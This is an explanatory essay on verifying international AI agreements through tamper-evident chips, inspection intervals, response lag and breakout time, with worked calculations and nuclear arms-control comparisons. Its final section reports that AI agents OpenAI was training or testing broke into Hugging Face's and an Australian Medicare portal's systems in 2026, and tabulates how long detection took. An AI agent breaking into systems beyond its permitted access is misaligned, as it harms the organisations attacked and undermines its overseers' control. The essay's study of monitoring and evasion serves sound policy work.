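# After tampering is detected: response time and the AI weights a violator keeps

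## What tamper detection does and what it leaves undone

In AI governance, tamper detection means checking whether the owner of an AI chip has interfered with the parts that record or restrict what the chip does. It belongs to a group of proposals under which governments would agree on rules for the largest AI projects and use the hardware to check compliance. Most of the equipment does not exist yet, and no treaty requires it. The proposals draw on nuclear arms control, where inspectors have spent decades looking for broken seals and missing material.

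### Chips, training and weights

An AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. During training, chips run text and other data through the model, compute how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After weeks or months of this, the developer has a usable model, stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. The amount of training is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

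*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how Meta trained a Llama 3 model of 405 billion weights on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 466 interruptions in 54 days. Hardware trouble caused most of the unexpected ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 less capable chips in 56 days. Both runs date from 2024 and are a poor guide to the size of today's runs. Because a run that is interrupted eight or nine times a day has to be able to resume, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights from which training can continue. A violator whose run ends early therefore still has the weights from the last checkpoint.

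Chips are the part of this process that a government can most easily get hold of, because they are physical objects and a large run needs thousands of them, whereas code and weights travel over a network. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which leaves out smaller users. Within that scope, a rule might cap the total FLOP of a training run or require safety tests before a developer releases a model widely. Scher and Thiergart accept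 that the size of a run is only a rough proxy for the danger of the result.

States would want verification because a state that holds back is at a disadvantage if its rival does not. A governed chip is an AI chip that its owner may use only within certain rules, and safeguards built into or attached to the chip check how it is used. These safeguards are vulnerable because the owner has the chip and may also have a laboratory.

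### Leaving a trace or disabling the chip

One detailed proposal is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). It places a small second processor, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world. This processor can observe the data and instructions going in and out, compare them with the rules, and sign statements about what the chip has done. A sealed enclosure surrounds the AI chip and the guarantee processor. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an attempt to break in would trigger the erasure of all secret information inside, including the key that signs those statements. The response could also include blowing many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, which would permanently disable it.

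Protection is tamper-evident if interference leaves traces that an inspector can find, and tamper-responsive if the device disables itself when it senses interference. Whether a device can disable itself makes a large difference. A chip that has lost its signing key can no longer produce valid signatures, but it can still do the arithmetic that training requires.

According to Petrie and Aarne, traces of tampering are enough for an agreement that only needs to verify what chips did in the past, provided that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. The signed record of what a chip did is believable if its enclosure is intact, and the parties know to suspect the record if someone has opened it. A guarantee about the future is harder to give, because the owner can still cut an intact seal later. For that, Petrie and Aarne say, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently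 before an attacker can get round the rules or extract the keys.

Tamper evidence may deter a covert violator, who wants to cheat while appearing to comply and so has reason to avoid leaving traces. An overt violator has decided to break the agreement openly and does not care what an inspector finds. Tamper evidence does nothing to stop an overt violator, though it may show when the breach happened.

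There are still decent reasons to rely on traces. A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, so engineers could have it ready sooner, and some of the methods, such as seals and round-the-clock cameras, are already used to monitor nuclear material. Self-disablement is harder to add. Capacitors that discharge a destructive voltage into the chip could be fitted to existing hardware, but the fuse-like elements that would disable it most thoroughly have to be part of the chip's original design. Self-disablement also raises a political difficulty, because someone else might find a way to trigger it, and Petrie and Aarne list sabotage among the risks of the whole scheme. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification device that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest that several parties should have to approve its use.

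Even where an agreement includes self-disablement, the parties would still have to look for traces of tampering if some enclosures fail without destroying the chip. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-states can likely defeat the best secure enclosures now available, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. Those products also protect small cryptographic modules, and an AI chip that gives off as much as 1,200 watts of heat is much harder to enclose.

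Petrie and Aarne write that tamper-evident enclosures, the cheaper option, are useful where inspectors can get at the chips and where "misuse does not need to be prevented immediately". The case for tamper evidence therefore depends on someone being able to act later, and on that being soon enough.

### Inspection at intervals

A broken seal has no effect until someone looks at it. In the simplest arrangement Scher and Thiergart describe, international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where their owner says they are. Nuclear inspection works similarly. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors return regularly to measure it, check the layout of the facilities and review the surveillance.

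Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an operator has opened one in ten governed chips at a large site, an inspector who picks 50 at random will miss all of the opened ones only about once in 200 visits (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). Even if the seals are poor and half of the opened chips look untouched, the operator escapes detection only about 8% of the time. This is why Petrie and Aarne are fairly relaxed about seals that an expert can defeat one at a time. Defeating them across a large share of a data centre without anyone noticing is much harder. Sampling works less well if the operator needs few chips. With one chip in a hundred opened, the same inspector finds nothing on 60% of visits.

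If inspectors come every six months, an operator who starts tampering the day after they leave has nearly six months before anyone can see the damage. Random visits would keep the operator from knowing when the next inspection will come, though a long gap could still happen by chance. Petrie and Aarne also mention having every chip send a frequent "all OK" signal and investigating any chip that stops sending it. That could shorten the wait considerably, but it would also produce many false leads, judging by how often ordinary hardware trouble interrupted Meta's run.

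Inspectors can only inspect what they know about. In Baker's review of the nuclear record, the strongest verification systems have had no known major failure, although there were few serious attempts to test them. An older system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A chip owner could similarly hide chips by reporting them lost, which Petrie and Aarne expect of violators who need only a few.

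### Iklé's question

In 1960, Fred Iklé considered what happens when detection works. He was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the US military. The main arms-control issue at the time was a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to spot a secret one. In his RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He put the argument to a wider public in *After Detection – What?*, published in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, where he wrote that a government may have excellent inspectors and still fail to deter a violator who expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

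In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) points out that Iklé meant the question literally, though people often quote it in resignation, and that he worked through the possible answers. Iklé had little faith in world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured state might drop them to protect other policies it cared about more. He divided military responses into restorative measures, which bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off than that. Restoration alone is a poor deterrent because a violator gains if it goes undetected and, if caught, only returns to where it would have been without the agreement, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

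Let p be the chance that inspectors catch the violation, G what the violator gains if they don't, K what it keeps even if they do, and L the loss that the response imposes on it. The expected value of cheating is then (1 − p)G + p(K − L). If the response only restores the earlier situation, K and L are both zero, and cheating has a positive expected value for any p below 1. If detection is certain (p = 1), the expected value is K − L, so a state that is sure to be caught will still cheat if it expects to keep more than it loses. In an agreement on governed chips, K is unlikely to be zero, because the violator may hold a copy of whatever it trained before the response took effect, and K grows the longer the response takes.

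Forty years after Iklé made his Cold War argument, Roberts concluded that the problem had hardly changed. He found developments that Iklé had not foreseen. The United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many with standing bodies to handle complaints, and the UN Security Council had become the court of last resort for several treaties. Many states complied without anyone having to punish them. But Roberts found few cases in which outsiders had brought a determined violator back into compliance, apart from those where the regime itself changed. He was somewhat optimistic, partly because the worst offenders in 2001 were isolated states that the major powers could combine against. An AI agreement between the United States and China, Scher and Thiergart's example, would lack that advantage, and in this respect looks more like the situation Iklé wrote about.

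### Detection time, action time and breakout

Iklé's argument is about consequences in general. Nuclear diplomats later added a measure of time to it with the concept of breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. In the 2015 negotiations with Iran, the US government wanted an agreement that would extend breakout time to at least a year. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency, explained in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that this year has to cover both detection time and action time, the time it takes to bring the violator back into compliance. He warned that administrative delays and arguments over the facts could easily use up several months.

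The same accounting applies to chips. The detection delay, D, runs from the start of the violation to its first sign. The response lag, L, runs from that sign to the moment the response takes effect. Their sum, D + L, is the exposure time, during which a violator can keep training. Breakout time, B, is the time the violator needs, from the start of the violation, to reach the forbidden result, which the agreement may define as a model of a certain size or one with a certain ability. B and D start at the same moment, so weeks spent prising open enclosures count towards both. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a comparable sum in an economic model of an AI pause, where the time a cheating country needs to catch up with the frozen frontier corresponds to B.

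This usage matches Heinonen's except that he counts the laboratory work that confirms a violation as part of detection. Here D ends at the first suspicion and confirmation is part of L, because a government that suspects a violation is in a different position from one that has seen nothing.

| Step | What has to happen | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An inspector, a sensor or a whistleblower turns up the first sign | D |
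| Confirm | Specialists establish that the sign means a violation and has no innocent cause | L |
| Decide | The parties, or a body acting for them, choose a response | L |
| Act | The response takes effect on the violator's chips | L |

In an invented case, an operator begins opening enclosures on 1 March. A visiting inspector notices a damaged seal on 1 May, and by 1 June a laboratory has ruled out an accident. The governments concerned agree on a response on 20 June, and the chips stop on 1 July. Detection (D) takes 61 days and the response (L) takes another 61, so the operator has 122 days. Half of that time passes before detection, even though the inspectors do their job properly.

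The last step ends when the chips stop, which may be some time after a government announces that they will stop. If the response is to withhold the next usage licence (a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or slows down), the chips keep running until the current licence expires.

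## How to add up the time a violator has

A response comes in time if it takes effect before the violator reaches the forbidden result, that is, if D + L < B. Inspectors have the most influence over D. L depends on laboratories and governments, and B depends on how many chips the violator has, how fast they run and how much training the forbidden result takes. Even with excellent inspectors, an agreement can fail if governments need three months to agree on a response. Slow governments may still act in time if the violator needs two years.

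In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what AI negotiators can learn from arms control, Daley (2026) wrote that a regime that finds a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants checks that work during a run, a quick procedure for challenging the other side, and consequences agreed in advance.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement caps every training run at 10^26 FLOP, and that an operator breaks the cap using 50,000 governed chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early plan for policing training runs by inspecting chips, lists the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 as 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips in a real run operate well below their peak because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Together the chips perform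 50,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 1.73 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the operator passes the limit on day 58.

Inspectors come every 30 days. The operator opens the enclosures as soon as they leave and starts training the same day. In practice, opening thousands of enclosures would take a while, which would help the inspectors. On day 30 the inspectors notice the damage. The run has used about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half the limit, and would reach the limit in about four weeks. A laboratory then takes 10 days to rule out an innocent cause, the governments take 14 days to choose a response, and the response takes 7 days to reach the chips, perhaps because the current usage licence has that long left. Training stops on day 61, at about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. D is 30 days, L is 31 and B is just under 58, so the response comes three days late.

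The inspectors found the run too late. The chips add another 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP during a 31-day response, so the inspectors would have had to find the run by day 26, before it reached 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A 5% overshoot may matter little if the parties set the official limit well below the level they are afraid of. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* argues that a model's error falls at best logarithmically as training grows, so missing a violation of less than twice the limit may have limited consequences. If the parties could live with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the operator would need 116 days, and an exposure of 61 days would be comfortable. Slack like this is reasonable, but the parties have to build it in on purpose, because a limit set at the dangerous level itself leaves none.

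The example also assumes that the operator starts from nothing, which favors the inspectors. An operator could openly train a model to 9 × 10^25 FLOP without breaking any rule, then open the enclosures, continue from the final weights and pass the limit in six days, long before any monthly visit. Iran's stockpile of partly enriched uranium had a similar effect. Before the interim deal of 2013, Iran held about 200 kilograms enriched to 20%, and enriching to that level takes about 90% of the effort of reaching weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Its breakout time was then two to three months. The interim deal made Iran dilute or convert that material, and the 2015 agreement limited what it could hold afterwards. An agreement on chips would need some equivalent, such as closer monitoring of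 anyone who holds a model near the limit.

### Which inputs matter most

The amount of training done by the time the chips stop is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times (D + L). Doubling the number of chips doubles that amount, but doubling only the inspection interval or only the response lag raises it by less, because each is only part of D + L. The table changes one input at a time.

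| Case | Operator passes the limit | Chips stop | Training when they stop (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example as above | day 58 | day 61 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 chips | day 29 | day 61 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 25,000 chips | day 116 | day 61 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| Inspections every 60 days | day 58 | day 91 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Inspections every 15 days | day 58 | day 46 | 7.9 × 10^25 |
| Response lag of 62 days | day 58 | day 92 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
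| Response lag of 15 days | day 58 | day 45 | 7.8 × 10^25 |

Doubling the number of chips doubles the result, and doubling either the interval or the lag raises it by about half. With 100,000 chips, the operator passes the limit the day before the inspectors arrive. With a lag of 31 days, anyone with more than about 93,000 chips can reach the limit before the response takes effect, even if the inspectors detect the tampering immediately.

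Speed per chip has the same effect as chip count and is harder to observe. If the 50,000 chips ran at their peak, they would pass the limit on day 24. Analysts of Iran's programme had the same difficulty with newer centrifuges, which lacked the decade of published performance data available for older ones. This helps explain why estimates of Iran's breakout time in June 2020 ranged from three to six months. The Arms Control Association adds that such estimates often rest on worst-case assumptions and measure what a country could do, not whether it intends to.

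Even the chip count is hard to settle, because several owners may pool their chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* considers a government that forces several firms to contribute to one training run, and suggests that an international inspectorate treat all owners as a single large one. If the violator is a state, the calculation should therefore use all the chips the state could bring together. Fifty thousand chips is not many by that standard. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 50,000 are about one in 400.

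Koopmanschap and Barten are mainly concerned with the limit. They expect that the compute needed to build a dangerous model may fall over time, as developers get more out of each operation. The parties would then have to lower the limit, and halving it shortens B as much as doubling the chips. Hidden sites would then become a serious problem. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At a hidden site, D lasts until a whistleblower or an intelligence agency exposes it. At the speed in the example, a hidden site of that size would need 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so intelligence agencies and governments would have more than nine months in total to find it and respond. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, they would have 29 days.

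Their analysis covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out the institutions that would settle disputes and penalise violators, and those institutions account for much of L.

### Choosing an inspection interval

In the worst case, D equals the whole interval between visits, so the interval has to be shorter than B − L. In the example, that is 57.9 − 31 = 26.9 days, so inspectors would have to visit at least every 26 days. The same subtraction gives the longest workable interval in other cases, assuming a limit of 10^26 FLOP and the same speed per chip.

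| Response lag | 25,000 chips | 50,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 108 days | 50 days | 21 days |
| 14 days | 101 days | 43 days | 14 days |
| 31 days | 84 days | 26 days | none |
| 60 days | 55 days | none | none |

Where the entry is "none", neither more frequent inspections nor continuous monitoring can help. The parties would have to cut the lag, allow each owner fewer chips, or lower the limit on openly declared training so that violators start further from the dangerous level. Heinonen warns of months of administrative delay, and with a lag of 90 days and monthly inspections, the condition holds only for owners with fewer than about 24,000 chips.

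The table also assumes that the first visit after the tampering catches it. In the earlier case with poor seals and a random sample of 50 chips, the operator escaped detection about 8% of the time. In the 50,000-chip example, an operator who gets through the first visit is already past the limit when the inspectors return on day 60. To catch the tampering in time even if one visit misses it, two intervals plus the lag have to fit inside B, which cuts the interval from 26 days to 13.

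*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calculates how many chips inspectors need to check. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, and inspectors check a random sample of chips at regular intervals. The basic version is meant to catch a prohibited run within a set time after it finishes, which would be too late here. To catch the run earlier, inspectors set their target at a fraction of the real limit and sample on a rolling basis, which takes more inspections. For an owner with 100,000 chips, about 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, and catching a run one-thirteenth that size takes about 771. In the 50,000-chip example, where inspectors have to find the run before it reaches 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the work would roughly double.

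Inspectors can act on a broken enclosure straight away, because it is a violation however little training has taken place. A fingerprint of the weights, by contrast, does not prove a violation if it is taken before the run reaches the limit, because the operator could have stopped there. The plan therefore only guarantees to catch runs that reach twice the limit.

How often inspectors visit is also a political matter. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both figures were judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, weighed against what foreign inspectors might learn, and neither came from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. An interval of 26 days means 14 visits a year to the sites where a country trains its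 most valuable models, twice what Washington asked for in 1963.

A faster response would reduce the number of visits needed. If the lag fell from 31 days to 14, the interval between visits could grow to 43 days, or eight or nine visits a year. Part of that reduction in lag is possible without anybody working faster. In the example, the governments wait for the laboratory before they start to discuss a response. If they started on the day of the finding, the 10-day and 14-day periods would overlap, L would fall to 21 days, and training would stop on day 51 at about 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A government that objects to frequent inspections therefore has a reason to want quick procedures for handling findings.

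### A window that shrinks

B does not change in the chip example, but it would over a pause lasting years. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has calculated how fast under one set of assumptions. His model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop work that makes their AI more capable and continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes that work, it advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first. It weakens as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that stays paused, twice its original lag.

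The compliant country responds in time only if its detection delay plus its implementation delay is shorter than the follower's catch-up time. If the pause is due to end before the follower could catch up, the planned restart protects the leader anyway. While both countries comply, the gap in capability stays the same, but both keep installing chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and, because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles every year. So a secret programme that starts later has more research capacity and catches up faster. The catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

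A fixed standard for detection therefore becomes too lax as the pause goes on. Suppose the parties build their monitoring to find cheating within a year, which is fast enough for cheating that starts on the first day of the pause. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 catches up with the leader after 8.61 months. If the monitors find the cheating after ten months, they have met their standard, but the follower has already overtaken the leader.

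The same growth would have a more severe effect in the 50,000-chip example, because the limit there is a fixed number of FLOP and diminishing returns do not reduce the effect. If the operator's stock of chips doubled every six months, B would fall from 58 days to 29 in that time. It would drop below the 31-day lag after about five and a half months, and from then on no inspection schedule would work.

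Gan also estimates how long an agreement could last. Both countries have to find the monitoring that deters cheating worth its cost, and in his example they do so only while the follower's catch-up time leaves at least 6.89 months for a response. With no implementation delay, this condition holds until month 18.9 of the pause. With a one-month delay it holds until month 14.8, and with a two-month delay until month 10.9. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months because the catch-up time shrinks by only about a quarter of a month for every month that passes.

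Faster growth in computing power also has a large effect. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the last date would again be month 10.9. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could make up six months in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin on these terms.

Gan describes his figures as a scenario, not a forecast. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the growth of computing power. The 6.89 months depend on the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and he writes that he has no evidence to guide them. Still, the catch-up time shrinks at any positive rate of growth. In the model, an agreement that also froze the follower's stock of chips would stop the shrinking.

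It is also debatable whether being overtaken is a disaster. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause. But the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the race first, in month 39.6. The window therefore matters if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because the country holding it can use it to do something irreversible.

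In Gan's model, the compliant country also responds by restarting its own programme rather than by stopping the violator's chips, and the implementation delay is the time the restart takes. In Iklé's terms this is a restorative measure. The violator keeps training, and the limit the agreement was meant to protect is gone. The practical advantage is that a government can restart its own laboratories without access to anyone else's hardware. Gan's dates therefore apply to countries that want to avoid falling behind. If the aim is that nobody trains the forbidden model, L has to be the time it takes to stop the violator, which could easily be longer.

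### How much breakout time to aim for

Negotiators can also start from the time they need and work out the limits from that. The best-known case is the 2015 agreement with Iran, which limited the country to enriching uranium with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years and to holding 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for 15. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, explains that these limits together raised Iran's breakout time to more than a year. Supporters said a year gave other countries time to react, while critics said it was too short.

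Iran's 12-month breakout time didn't include the work of turning the material into a working weapon, which former US officials thought would take about another year. A single untested bomb would also have been of limited use, so a government that wanted a real deterrent would have needed material for several. Other countries therefore had more time than the 12 months suggested. An AI violator probably faces a shorter delay between finishing a training run and using the model, and it needs only one set of weights because it can copy them. A 12-month breakout time for AI would be a smaller buffer than Iran's. Iran's figure also covered only declared sites, although US intelligence thought Iran was more likely to try to build a bomb at secret ones. A breakout time for AI based only on declared chips would have the same weakness.

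A proposal posted on an online forum in September 2026 borrows the Iranian design, but with a much longer margin. It would limit permitted AI systems so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from there to a gravely dangerous system, meaning one that could do AI research entirely by itself or help people make biological weapons. The margin is wide because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. A kilogram of enriched uranium does not help to enrich the next one, but a better AI model speeds up work on its successor, so the last stretch may go faster than the ones before it. Even if the estimate is far too high, the margin is meant to leave a year, which is about what slow institutions need. The author concedes that any such number is somewhat arbitrary.

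In the chip example, suppose the permitted limit stays at 10^26 FLOP but the danger begins at 10^27. An operator with 50,000 chips and a lawful model at the limit would need about 17 months to reach the dangerous level, so a response that takes effect after 61 days would come well before then. To guarantee two years, the parties would have to limit each operator to about 36,000 chips, and to guarantee three years, about 24,000. Unlike the forum proposal, this calculation treats every FLOP as equally productive, so the real allowances would be lower. Both involve the same trade-off, in which a pause that permits more capable models has to allow fewer chips.

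Two to three years would allow for much slower detection and government response than Gan's 12 months at the start of a pause. Growing stocks of chips would also shorten that time, so the proposal makes the limit adjustable. If someone leaks a more efficient training method, or publishes the weights of a model above the limit, the body in charge would lower the permitted capability or the number of chips each operator may hold.

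The author believes that AI research could become fully automatic within one to two years at the current pace. If so, freezing AI development at its present level would not provide a breakout time of two to three years. The proposal therefore suggests destroying the weights of some of the most capable existing models, including GPT-6.

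## Confirming that an anomaly is a violation

The response lag begins when an inspector finds an anomaly but does not yet know its cause. A seal on a governed chip may have cracked when a courier dropped the crate, or peeled after months beside hardware that gives off a kilowatt of heat. A sensor in the enclosure may be faulty, or a technician may have opened the enclosure to replace a part and forgotten to record the repair. Each of these can leave much the same trace as an attempt to evade the rules.

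Electronic checks are no easier to interpret. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a mismatch in a chip's records could come from a cheating operator, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or a mistake in the checking software. Cosmic rays are a minor worry. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that put memory errors at up to one and up to thirty per billion hours of a device's operation, and even at the higher rate 50,000 chips would produce only about one error a month. Rounding is a more ordinary cause. Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and re-running a computation may not match the record even when no one has cheated. For models already in use, Baker and colleagues suggest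 whole-number arithmetic and a common rounding procedure.

Cankaya worries that the agreement will soon collapse under false accusations if inspectors treat every fault as a deliberate violation, and that a cheat will use "malfunction" as an excuse if inspectors readily accept it. He wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn what causes false alarms, and to agree on a procedure of increasingly intrusive investigation that always ends in a finding of either error or malice. He has not worked out a procedure that both sides would accept, and asks his readers for suggestions.

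### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose inspectors check 200 chips with a test that wrongly flags 0.5% of untouched chips. At an honest site they should expect one false alarm per visit, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%. If the operator has opened 2% of its chips, the sample will include at least one of them 98% of the time (1 − 0.98^200). Inspectors will therefore almost always flag at least one chip at a dishonest site, but they will also do so on most visits to honest sites.

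A flag on its own is weak evidence. If the parties think before a visit that there is a 5% chance that the operator has opened 2% of its chips, finding at least one flag raises that chance only to about 8%. Testing fewer chips doesn't help much. With a sample of 50, the chance of a false alarm at an honest site falls to 22%, but the chance of including an opened chip falls to 64%. If inspectors reacted only to four or more flags, an honest site would trigger an alarm on about 2% of visits, but a site with 2% of its chips opened would fail to trigger one on about a quarter of visits.

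Testing the flagged chips again reduces the expected number of false alarms from one per visit to 0.005 (200 chips × 0.005 × 0.005), or one in 200 visits, if the second test also has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and its errors are independent of the first test's. If a chip fails both tests, the chance that the operator is cheating rises from 5% to about 90%.

Real tests are less independent than that, because one innocent cause can affect both. Heat that warps an enclosure may change how the seal looks and also disturb the sensor wiring underneath. If one in ten of the first test's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second test, the expected number of false alarms that pass both tests is about 0.1 per visit, twenty times higher than if the tests were independent. The chance that the operator is cheating when both tests raise an alarm is then only about one in three. The second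 test should therefore measure something physically different from the first.

Confirmation matters most when only a few chips are flagged. To carry out the 50,000-chip training run described earlier, an operator would have to open nearly all the enclosures, and inspectors would see flags on almost all of them instead of one in 200. Few innocent causes, such as a bad batch of seals or a cooling failure, could produce so many flags, and inspectors can check for these by seeing whether the flags cluster in certain delivery batches or at the hot end of the hall. A few flags are harder to judge because they could come from noise or from an operator who has only just begun tampering.

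### From first sign to finding

Confirmation involves several checks, and each of them can run late.

| Step | What inspectors learn from it | What can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat test | Whether the first instrument was wrong | Inspectors have no second kind of instrument with them |
| Laboratory examination | Whether the damage came from a tool, heat or a knock | Transport, queues, and rivals who each insist on their own laboratory |
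| Operator's explanation | Whether a repair or accident accounts for the damage | Late or vague answers, claims of secrecy |
| Wider sample | Whether the problem affects one chip or thousands | Site access, and the number of enclosures to open up or scan |
| Check of usage records | What the chips were doing | Deleted records, or a slow and disputed re-run of the work |

The operator's explanation can settle the matter quickly if, for example, a dated repair log matches the replaced part. Baker and colleagues list a request for clarification as their first option, and they note that arms control scholars have praised permanent commissions in which experts from all sides deal with ambiguities as they come up. The next option is a focused investigation, with more sampling and more analysts for the suspicious site. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can respond to an ambiguous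 finding by measuring a facility's entire nuclear inventory again, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in the expense because it gives operators a reason to avoid anomalies caused by carelessness.

More intrusive methods come after that. The compliance tests could disclose more than a yes or no, and more people could examine the operator's declarations, starting with its own employees. Eventually, the inspectors might read the operator's code, which would give up the confidentiality that persuaded it to accept inspection. At least some of these methods need the operator's cooperation.

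Governments will want to know whether the opened chips trained anything, and usage records can help them judge how serious the violation is. In Cankaya's design, devices on the network cables record the data passing between chips. The operator keeps that data, and the inspectors hold only cryptographic fingerprints of it, which would no longer match if the operator altered the data. The inspectors can later demand a random portion and re-run the work in a sealed environment, but only if the operator still has the data. Baker and colleagues suggest storing such data for perhaps a few days, especially when nobody has found a discrepancy, because they worry about leaks of medical or classified information. With inspections every 26 days, the records from the first weeks of a violation could be gone before anyone looked at the seals. Keeping them longer would not be expensive, since Baker and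 colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it. The parties would have to choose between keeping sensitive data for longer and knowing less about what happened.

A violator also has good reason to stall. In the 50,000-chip example, each day of delay adds 1.7% of the permitted training total, so three weeks adds more than a third. Outright refusal is easier to deal with. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. An operator who always answers, but late and with the wrong files, is harder to accuse. A deadline for each step would help if missing it had the same consequence as refusing.

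Inspectors can also cause delay. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends cheap, nearly continuous checks on where exported chips are, with a video or on-site inspection whenever an anomaly appears. Video is easier to fake, and on-site visits take a lot of staff. The US agency that enforces the export rules has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar doubts that the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough. More automatic checks would produce more anomalies for the same few investigators, and Cankaya expects his system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. At a million checks a day, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce about one false alarm a day.

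### Heinonen's timetable for Iran

The nuclear case gives some idea of how long confirmation takes when specialists already have laboratories and procedures. In his Washington Institute fact sheet, Heinonen expected the IAEA to notice a violation by Iran within two weeks at worst if Iran made no attempt to hide it. The agency would then confirm the finding with the Iranian authorities, and its Board of Governors would need another week or two to take a formal step such as referring the matter to the UN Security Council.

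Confirming a violation would take longer if Iran concealed it. Inspectors would rely on environmental samples, which they analyse for traces of enriched uranium. There are many samples and the analysis is meticulous, so results would take at least two months. If they showed higher enrichment than Iran had declared, the agency would have to take more samples. Heinonen thought the second round and Iran's clarifications would take at least another month, even on a fast track. He estimated that this would leave other countries three or four months to act.

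A chip enclosure may be quicker to examine than a set of dust samples. But no treaty laboratory for AI chips exists, so the worked example's 10 days for confirmation are a guess. If confirmation took three months, the response lag would be 111 days, nearly twice the time the operator in that example needs to reach the limit.

### Two incidents from 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long it can take to work out what happened after a break-in. In both, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) that OpenAI was training or testing broke into other organisations' computers. Neither incident involved tampering with AI chips, and no treaty applied to either. The table counts days from the break-in, taking 11 July as the start of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and 18 June as the date an agent got into the statistics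 portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent system | 5 |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI learns that its own agents were responsible | 9 |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish detailed reports | 46 |
| Medicare | OpenAI's security team has the break-in on record | 55 |
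| Medicare | OpenAI emails the Australian government | 84 |
| Medicare | The government agency confirms the flaw | 89 |

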